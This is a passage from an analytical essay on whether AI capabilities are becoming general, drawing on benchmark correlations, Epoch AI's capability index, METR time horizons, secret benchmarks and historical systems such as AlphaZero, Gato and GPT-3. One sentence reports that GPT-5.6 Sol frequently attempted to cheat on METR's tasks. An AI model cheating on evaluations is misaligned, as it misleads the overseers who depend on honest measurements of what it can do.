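Robotics, Lee's starting point, has produced an apparent counterexample. In August 2026, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described the latest model from the robotics company Generalist AI. A person spends 3 to 12 seconds demonstrating a task, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet. The recording goes into the model's 30 seconds of memory, and the robot tries the task without any change to the model's weights. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on average over ten tasks.

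Generalist AI also trained the model on each task, using five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) and ten updates to the weights. Success rose to 83 percent. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of updates. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent, so they probably rearranged abilities the model already had. The company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

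This is among the clearest published cases of a new task needing very little data, and RL on checkable tasks played no part in it. The ability appeared after Generalist AI had pretrained for more than eight months on an enormous amount of general experience, all of it recordings of physical work and none of it simulated. Each extra task then needed little more data. A company that could record enough office work to do the same could avoid much of the cost that Lee describes.

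The result comes from Generalist AI, which sells the technology, and the tasks were short and simple. The company says it didn't tailor its training data to them, but the model may have seen many similar movements among nearly two million recorded scenes. The company also didn't publish the same test for its earlier models, so outsiders can't calculate how fast the number of demonstrations needed has fallen.

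### Could learning on the job be enough?

Optimists at the AI companies argue, in reply to Ord and Patel, that it hardly matters if training wastes data, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Patel himself states this argument well. Users need a model that learns quickly during a session. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model that could hold six months of experience in its context might not need to update its weights at all.

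The Earthborne Rangers test checks this answer almost directly. Its results were bad for the optimists' case until the summer of 2026. The latest results support it, at least for a game that lasts a few hours and has fixed rules. Nobody has shown the same over months of work in a real organisation.

Patel objects that context takes far more storage than weights do. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads in a session, while its weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training data, some 35 million times less. He argues that human memory compresses too, and that this compression is part of how people understand things. A model that keeps everything word for word may never learn the general lesson.

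On-policy self-distillation is one way to get the lessons from a session back into the weights. It trains the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it would make with the whole session there. This needs no grader, and it gives the model a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. Patel thinks that by the end of 2027 models might work alongside someone for a week and, after a thumbs-up, absorb what they learned. Each round could extend a model's skills into related fields for which nobody had built a training environment.

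If each new task took less data and practice to learn, transfer from mathematics and code would matter less. RL on checkable tasks would only have to make a model competent enough to start learning from real work. Improvement over repeated attempts would be an earlier sign of general capability than any score in a held-out domain, because the model would gain the ability to learn before the skills it learned with it.

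### Who has the data

Outsiders can already track how much practice models need within a session. They would give each new model the same unfamiliar tasks and count the attempts it needs to reach a fixed score, with a control run that starts afresh on each attempt. Epoch AI's learning score is a similar measure. The public part of EdgeBench would allow a larger test, but its mix of fields is poor. ByteDance Seed (2026) has released 51 of the 134 tasks, including all eight games and 14 of the 19 optimisation problems, but only four of the 19 professional tasks. Developers can now train on those 51, so a fair test of future models needs the private tasks too.

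Researchers can also measure how much training a new task takes in models with public weights. They would choose a field that developers are unlikely to have covered, write a few thousand tasks, and find out how many each generation of models must train on to reach a set score. Where a developer publishes versions from before and after RL, researchers could calculate how much RL alone reduces that number. Models with public weights trail the leading ones by some months, so the warning would come later but still be useful.

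Some prices of environments are public, but they are easy to misread. If a company still spends $1 billion a year on tasks when their average price falls from $1,000 to $500, it is buying twice as many. Tasks may be cheaper only because AI now writes them, as DeepSeek's agent did. A fall in the number of tasks per domain would be far more informative, but vendors don't publish that number.

The leading AI companies have the records that would settle this question, including how many tasks they used in each field, how the pass rate rose during training, and how much computing power the training took. A company could use these records to plot how many attempts its models needed to reach, say, a 50 percent pass rate in the first, tenth and thirtieth field. The fields would have to be about equally hard to begin with, because a company that started with the easy ones would need more attempts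 in later fields even if earlier training was helping more and more. The company could publish this curve without naming the fields or revealing any tasks.

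## Do scores on different tests rise together, and does that show generality?

AI companies keep most of their training records private, but they publish test scores with every release, and those scores rise together. A model that leads its rivals at graduate-level science usually leads them at code and competition mathematics too. Either one general ability or separate training for each test could produce this pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of generality. Performance on tasks that developers could not prepare for would be much better evidence.

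### How statisticians find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explained this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same statistics to AI models instead of people.

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard tests count equally, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

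Ten tests have 45 pairwise correlations. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes them by finding the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If its weights are all positive, a model with a high total tends to do well on every test, and researchers call the component a general factor. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

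Suppose every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, which is zero or higher. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.7, the general factor accounts for 3.8/5, or 76 percent, of the variance in scores. That share would still be 20 percent if the tests were unrelated, so it means little unless you know the number of tests. Krakauer reports that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test batteries.

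A general factor summarises the scores without explaining them. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor also appears if people have many small, independent abilities and different tests draw on overlapping sets of them.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with scores on at least eight of them. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. Its main weights were all between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single field dominated it. Most models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. These estimates leave out a model's own quirks, which may have made the first component look a little stronger.

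The second component was much weaker and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

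Anthropic concentrated on coding and other agentic work, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which each ability has to be developed separately. However, the models at both extremes date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may have different strengths and weaknesses.

Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlations, which use only the order of the models on each test and so are less sensitive to one test being harder than the other. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method reverses the last two figures in one place, but its main summary gives them in this order.) A model's rank in mathematics therefore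 predicts its rank in code nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models with scores on both tests.

### One number for each model

Because the scores move together so closely, Epoch AI combines them into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

performance = σ(α[*C* − *D*])

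*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 0.5.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 27 percent, and one with 160 would score 73 percent. The same 20-point difference between 180 and 200 would raise the score only from 95 to 99 percent. Scores on nearly solved tests therefore give little information about which model is better, and the index relies more on harder tests.

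Epoch AI estimates every *C*, *D* and α together, from the scores of models that have taken overlapping sets of tests. The fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for questions with known errors and for guessing, so that a model choosing answers at random gets zero. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

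The index rose faster after RLVR arrived. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that kind of reasoning. An early-warning system might look for a sudden acceleration like this across dozens of tests, but the index can't show whether training on some tasks improved performance on others or whether the training simply covered more of the kinds of tasks being tested.

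Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, its mathematics scores are what Epoch AI would expect from a generally stronger model. These indices help identify one model's strengths, but they are less useful for measuring whether the fields where AI is weak are catching up, because Epoch AI scales every field's index to the same level as the general one.

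### Old models make correlations look stronger

Two tests can appear related only because newer models are better at both. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two models from 2026 score 80 and 90 on the first test and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each year, the better model on one test is the worse one on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95. Using ranks instead of scores reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the rank correlation is still 0.6.

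Epoch AI acknowledges that this affects its own figures. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release dates by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only the amount by which each model was above or below it. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Release dates had inflated the share, but most of it remained, so a model that is unusually good for its age on one test tends to be unusually good on the others.

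Even if models of the same age that score higher on one test also score higher on others, that doesn't prove a single ability. Companies differ in how much they spend, and they release small, cheap models alongside large ones. A large model from a rich company could beat the others on every test because its developer paid for more training in every field.

Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened. Its share was 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those from the following six months. He thinks companies had begun to specialise. But each period has only seven models, and average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the differences between them shrink and chance matters more, which weakens correlations even if nobody specialises. For the period after September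 2024, when reasoning models arrived, he had complete scores for only four models, too few for a statistical test.

His other argument for specialisation is weaker than it looks. When he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero once it is removed. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on another. With *K* tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five. The two correlations that remained positive are more informative. They were between hard mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and short programming problems.

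### Would four numbers be better than one?

No single scale can rank both people and models well. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite. In August 2026, one research group extended Epoch AI's index to four skills and added human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. The skills roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests.

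The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version did. Part of the improvement probably came from including people in the data, because their strengths differ so much from those of models. However, only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills, so the group had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently. A warning based on changes in these four skills would therefore partly reflect the assumptions.

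### Two companies with the same scores

More careful statistics can't show whether scores rise together because of one general ability or because many separate skills were trained at once. Suppose Company A improves one general ability, which raises all its scores. Company B has ten teams, each training one skill that has no effect on the other nine, and it raises all ten budgets with every release. Both companies could then have the same scores on tests of those ten skills.

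| Release | Mathematics, A and B | Law, A and B | Each of eight other trained tests, A and B | Unprepared test, A | Unprepared test, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 27 | 12 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 | 80 | 55 | 75 | 57 | 12 |

At both companies, scores on every pair of trained tests have a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the variation in a PCA. An analyst who had only those ten tests could not tell the companies apart, however many releases there were, because the difference appears on the test that neither company prepared for.

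In practice, Company B's teams would not all succeed at the same rate, so its models would have an uneven profile, perhaps like Claudiness. But Company A's models could also have an uneven profile if it added some specialised training for its customers.

### Predicting the score on an unfamiliar test

Epoch AI proposes a test along the lines of the table's last two columns: find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no developer has trained on it, and check whether scores follow the general factor. If the general factor is contingent, a model's index would predict little about its score on that benchmark.

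A tester could use this as an early signal by first estimating the difficulty and slope of the unusual benchmark from older models alone. The formula then gives an expected score for each new model. If it predicts 60 percent for a model with an index of 160, a result near 60 means that the model's gains on familiar tests have extended to the unfamiliar one as much as they did in earlier models. A result of 35 would suggest that much of the model's rise on the index came from preparation. If several new models in a row scored well above their predicted scores, general ability would be growing faster than the familiar tests indicate.

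Epoch AI already makes such a comparison for Earthborne Rangers, the board game that models only recently began to learn through practice. Its chart marks models that play better or worse than expected from their index scores.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), released in July, is meant to be a cleaner test because developers can't identify the task. It consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI won't name. Its software plays random games, stops partway through and keeps the positions that have a single best move. A model reads each position as text and submits one move, which is correct only if it matches the answer. To keep the game secret, Epoch AI publishes no instructions, sample positions or records of play.

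The design closely follows Epoch AI's open benchmark *Chess Puzzles* (2025), on which no leading model solved 40 percent of the puzzles in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 64 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Epoch AI also gave five experienced players samples of 20 puzzles, and the best two got 75 percent. The fast rise in model scores could be a sign of transfer, since chess has little commercial value. It could also come from direct training, because developers can generate unlimited chess problems and have a free program check the answers, which makes chess ideal for RLVR.

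If chess scores rise quickly while scores on the secret game stay below the level predicted from the index, training on chess is the more likely explanation for the chess gains. If both rise as predicted, the case for a general skill is stronger. With only 100 puzzles, one model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a small gap for a single model would be weak evidence. Epoch AI also includes the secret game among the index's 59 benchmarks, so a tester should recalculate the index without the game to avoid using a score to predict itself.

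Even a clear success would be limited evidence of generality. Finding the best move in a game is formal, step-by-step reasoning with a definite answer, and small experiments have already found transfer between tasks of that kind. A secret benchmark in contract negotiation or patient care would test transfer to a very different kind of task, but human experts would have to grade it.

### Nobody outside knows what a model has practised

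Epoch AI points out a more basic difficulty with its proposal, which is that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. Keeping the game secret prevents a developer from preparing for this benchmark on purpose, but not by accident. The game is well known, so pretraining text probably includes its rules and advice on strategy. A developer might also have trained on hundreds of automatically generated games and puzzles, including this one.

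A secret test can also stop being secret. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, Epoch AI has to send it the positions, and a developer that looked through its records could in principle recognise the game. A public test loses its value faster. One example is Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights through a tower. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but now won more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest. That improvement could have come from general ability or from training on similar games, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

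The choice of tests introduces another bias. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Researchers also have less reason to publish an unusual test that models pass at the first attempt. A collection of published unusual tests would therefore make models look narrower than they are. Testers can avoid this by choosing subjects in advance, ideally at random from a long list, and publishing every result.

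### Comparing fields by the length of the task

Correlations show whether scores in different fields rise and fall together, but not how far apart a model's skills in those fields are. A score of 60 percent in law may represent a very different level of skill from 60 percent in code. METR's time horizon puts fields on a common scale, the time human professionals take to complete a task. METR groups tasks by this time and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which normally falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

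METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold difference is a delay of nearly two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

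Some of these figures are rough. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for several benchmarks it estimated how long the tasks take humans. The method also fails where longer tasks aren't harder. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so METR gave no time horizon for video.

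On OSWorld, the main test of computer use, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of failures, according to its developers. If a developer fixed the clicking, the horizon for computer use could jump without any improvement in general ability. Anyone who treats a jump in one weak field as a warning of general capability first needs to find out what had been limiting performance there.

In its *Time Horizon* notes from January 2026, METR (2026) still held that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts the same for economically valuable work as a whole. But the measurement has become less reliable for the most capable models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found in June that the result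 depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which were more frequent than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

### Is the spread narrowing?

The distance between a strong field and a weak one is easiest to follow as a number of doublings:

spread = log2(*h*strong / *h*weak)

Here *h* is the time horizon in each field. If a model's horizon is 200 minutes for software and 6.25 minutes for legal research, the ratio is 32 and the spread is five doublings. If both horizons then double three times in a year, to 1,600 and 50 minutes, the gap in minutes grows eightfold but the spread is still five doublings.

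By this measure, the evidence doesn't show a general narrowing. Computer use, the weakest of the agent skills in METR's comparison, has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. But these scores and running times can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, and METR used a different version of the test. Developers also train models on computer use directly, so any catching up may well come from that training rather than from more general ability. Self-driving was falling further behind software in 2025. At the rates METR measured, the time horizon for software was doubling over two more times a year than the one for self-driving.

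METR said it had too few weak fields to tell whether they tend to catch up or stagnate. Its comparison barely covered management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A better comparison would include perhaps ten weak fields, use new human timings, and give each generation of models the same tasks.

A possible sign of transfer is that the horizons in several weak fields start to double faster than the software horizon, while the software horizon keeps its own pace. In the example, the legal research horizon might double five times in a year instead of three, reaching 200 minutes and reducing the spread to three. If the developer had bought no legal training, and other untrained fields sped up in the same period, transfer would be the most likely cause. Software has to keep its pace because the spread also narrows when software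 slows down or its test becomes too easy to register further gains.

Even a constant spread would be concerning, however, because lagging fields could still improve quickly. If legal research stayed five doublings behind software and both horizons doubled every four months, the legal research horizon would grow from about six minutes to a full working day in a little over two years.

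## Were the advances in generality before 2025 visible in advance?

The advances in generality before 2025 were only partly visible beforehand. By early 2020, researchers knew that larger language models predicted text better, and by roughly how much, but not which skills would come with better prediction or at what model size. Around the same time, DeepMind built several RL systems whose results looked like early signs of general ability, but their skills barely transferred beyond the games and simulated worlds they were trained in. A useful indicator would have risen for GPT-3 and stayed flat for those systems, and few of the obvious candidates would have done both.

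### AlphaZero: one method, three separate players

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It used almost the same settings for all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo.

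Only the training method was general, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from random weights for each game, so practice at chess contributed nothing to Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. In *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, Brand (2026) points out that DeepMind also started from scratch when it studied chess with altered rules. He wonders why nobody trained a single network to play every variant, if that was possible.

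AlphaZero would have misled anyone who judged generality by how little work developers needed to add a new field. Experts had spent decades writing chess knowledge into programs, while AlphaZero needed a few hours and no expert. Its results in three games also rose together. But it learned each game from scratch, using the same 700,000 training steps, so it covered more games with little extra work without carrying over what it had learned from the others. Nobody reported a transfer ratio, and a direct test would have been awkward because each game encoded boards and moves differently.

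### Procgen: thousands of levels to learn one game

OpenAI's Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates their levels, so testers can always produce new ones. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but badly on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

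In another experiment, agents always met the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels, creating what Cobbe and colleagues call an "illusion of meaningful progress". Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The standard test at the time, a set of Atari games, had a similar weakness because agents kept meeting nearly identical situations.

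A rising training score would therefore have wrongly suggested growing generality, while the score on unseen levels accurately measured a narrow kind of generalisation. The experiments support the idea that varied practice helps agents generalise, and larger networks also generalised better. But each agent played only one game, and Chollet would call its success on new levels local generalisation.

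### XLand and AdA: fast learners in a single world

DeepMind went much further with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program combines terrain, objects, opponents and goals into new games. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on about 700,000 games. The agent earned some reward in every held-out test task that a human could solve, and it succeeded at hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either.

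An agent can earn "some reward" by being in the right position for a single moment, so the team's fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. It showed that earlier practice greatly reduced the training each new task needed. On a set of hand-made tasks, the agent averaged 39 percent of the maximum score without further practice and 77 percent after about 30 minutes of extra training on each. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9 percent.

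The agent's failures show the limits of its generality. The training worlds had no inescapable pits, so when a test included a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there. It could improvise one ramp to reach a higher floor, but failed when it needed several.

In the follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind added hidden rules that the agent had to discover by experiment, such as two objects vanishing or turning into something else when they touched. The new agent, AdA, learned in context, keeping its memory across several trials at each task. More trials improved its score on over 80 percent of the held-out tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. AdA adapted better with larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of training tasks, which DeepMind expanded from 200 million to 25 billion.

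AdA showed strong early signs of generality. It learned within a session, on tasks it had never seen, and did so better as its training became more varied. But it failed a task that people could do, in which it had to use one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in XLand. Every test also took place in the same world, with the same controls and physics. The systems that became broadly useful in the next few years were language models, which learned mainly from text.

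This is the most troubling false alarm of the four RL cases, because Epoch AI's learning score also measures improvement over repeated attempts, and AdA would have scored high on it. AdA's held-out tasks were a weak test because they came from the same world as the training tasks. A board game that an unrelated company designed for people is a much better test, provided the developer hasn't trained on anything close to it.

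### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022). Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that what remained was mostly a matter of scale. Gato had 1.2 billion weights. It learned by imitating recordings of specialist RL agents, together with text and images, rather than through RL of its own.

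Gato reached at least half the specialists' score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks. But it had trained on those tasks, so the count measures how many tasks one network could learn, not how well it could handle new ones. Training so broadly also seems to have reduced its skill at some tasks. Gato matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person at 44.

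Reed and colleagues also measured transfer by keeping four tasks out of the training data. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once, too few to learn a new task from a demonstration, so they fine-tuned a smaller version on a limited number of demonstrations. Pretraining on all the training data gave the best results in a pole-balancing task and a simulated assembly task. In an apple-collecting task, pretraining on similar tasks alone did just as well. In Atari boxing, a network with random initial weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one.

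The clearest transfer came on a real robot. After 500 demonstrations of placing a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded in one attempt out of 200. However, Gato had already been trained on thousands of recordings of a robot placing red blocks on blue ones. Readers who looked at the held-out results rather than the number of tasks would have concluded that its skills transferred to similar tasks and not much further. DeepMind later built a robot-arm system, RoboCat, on Gato, but scaling up Gato did not produce general AI.

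Not everyone at the time expected breadth to come from RL. In October 2021 Eric Jang, then a robotics researcher at Google, argued in *Just Ask for Generalization* that generalisation depends mainly on how much varied data a model can absorb, and that RL is bad at absorbing it because an agent needs more attempts as its tasks become more varied. He recommended training a model on diverse data by imitation, then asking it for the desired behaviour. This was a sound reading of the evidence, although much of that evidence had already come from GPT-3.

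### What GPT-2 and the scaling curves had shown

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its advance was few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task in context from a handful of worked examples. RL played no part in this, but people who expect RL to generalise, including the founders of the company Mechanize, now often cite GPT-3 as a precedent.

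GPT-2 had given only a weak hint of the ability to learn from few or no examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 answered 4 percent of the questions in one factual test and trailed the best system by more than 35 points on a conversational test. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

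The other evidence was a curve. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size. If data and computing power aren't the limit, then approximately

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *N*c a constant. By this formula, going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's should cut the loss by about 30 percent. But the formula doesn't predict which skills would come with that reduction. Brown and colleagues argued only that loss tends to track performance on many tasks, so in-context learning might plausibly improve strongly with scale too. Their argument was well reasoned, and in-context learning did improve strongly with scale.

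"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports results for eight models of different sizes, so we can check in hindsight how well the smaller models' scores would have predicted the largest model's. The table gives few-shot scores on SuperGLUE (language understanding), TriviaQA (factual questions), a puzzle that involves removing stray symbols from a word, and two-digit addition. The last row gives a forecast for the largest model, from a straight line fitted to the scores of the six smallest models against the logarithm of their size.

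| Weights | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | Removing symbols | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 50.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 56.2 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 56.8 | 26.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 60.0 | 32.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 64.3 | 42.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 63.6 | 51.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 66.9 | 57.5 | 27.3 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 73.2 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 100.0 |
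| *Forecast for 175 billion* | *77* | *89* | *19* | *18* |

The forecast is close for SuperGLUE, too high for TriviaQA and far too low for the other two. An S-shaped curve, which suits scores between 0 and 100 better, still predicts only about 36 percent for addition. Outsiders could not have made even these forecasts, because OpenAI published the small models' results together with GPT-3's. In 2019 outsiders had GPT-2, which is closest in size to the model in the 1.3-billion row.

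One measurement did foreshadow the later advances. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than scores without examples, so larger models gained more from the examples. On SuperGLUE, the examples added 9.6 points for the smallest model, 14.2 for the one with 2.7 billion weights and 15.0 for the largest. The trend was uneven, and results on single tasks could be misleading. On two-digit addition, the model with 13 billion weights scored 73.0 with one example but only 55.5 with fifty.

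GPT-3 also needed far less task-specific data. It beat BERT-Large, an earlier model, on SuperGLUE with fewer than eight examples per task, while BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 examples. AdA had also learned quickly, but only on tasks from one simulated world. GPT-3's fast learning was a much more trustworthy sign of generality because its tests came from dozens of research groups that had designed them for other purposes.

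GPT-3 still lacked some skills. It scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

### Were the sudden jumps real?

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic became a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. One was the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed, on which Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, beat chance.

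Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

probability of success = *p*^10

At a per-step accuracy of 0.80, the model completes about 11 percent of tasks, and at 0.95 it completes about 60 percent. This improvement looks like a leap on a chart of completed tasks but an ordinary 15-point gain on a chart of per-step accuracy. Counting completed tasks also hides differences between weaker models. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 completes about one task in a thousand, so on a test of 100 tasks it will probably score zero, just like a model at 0.30.

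Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for near misses. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores of GPT-3 family models rose steadily with model size. They could also create apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

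Per-step accuracy can give early warning of a jump in completed tasks. A tester who recorded per-step accuracies of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 in successive models could have expected about 0.95 next, and so a success rate near 60 percent on a ten-step task. But the tester would have to know the steps beforehand, and few people could list the steps in choosing a research direction. The jump also matters in practice, because a model that gets nine of ten steps right hasn't completed the task.

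Scoring doesn't explain every jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Better measurements would have made many jumps predictable, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but not necessarily all of them.

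### Forecasting from models that already exist

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) tried to forecast such abilities without training any models. Their *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses published scores of about 100 open models. A principal component analysis reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities. In a version with just one capability, *S*, the method has two steps:

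*S* = *a*f × log *C* + *b*f

score on a new task = σ(*w* × *S* + *v*)

*C* is the computing power used in training. The constants *a*f and *b*f differ between model families, because some developers get more capability from the same computing power. The second step fits an S-shaped curve, with constants *w* and *v*, to the weaker models and uses it to forecast stronger ones.

In one test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves only to models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The curves mostly predicted well how models with ten or more times as much compute would score on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on tests of multi-step agent work from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

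That is a useful lead, but it depends on two conditions. Some weaker models must already score above chance, or there is nothing to fit, and new models must turn general capability into particular skills in the same way as old ones. OpenAI's o1 cast doubt on the second condition four months after the paper appeared, because RL had improved its mathematics and code far more than most other skills.

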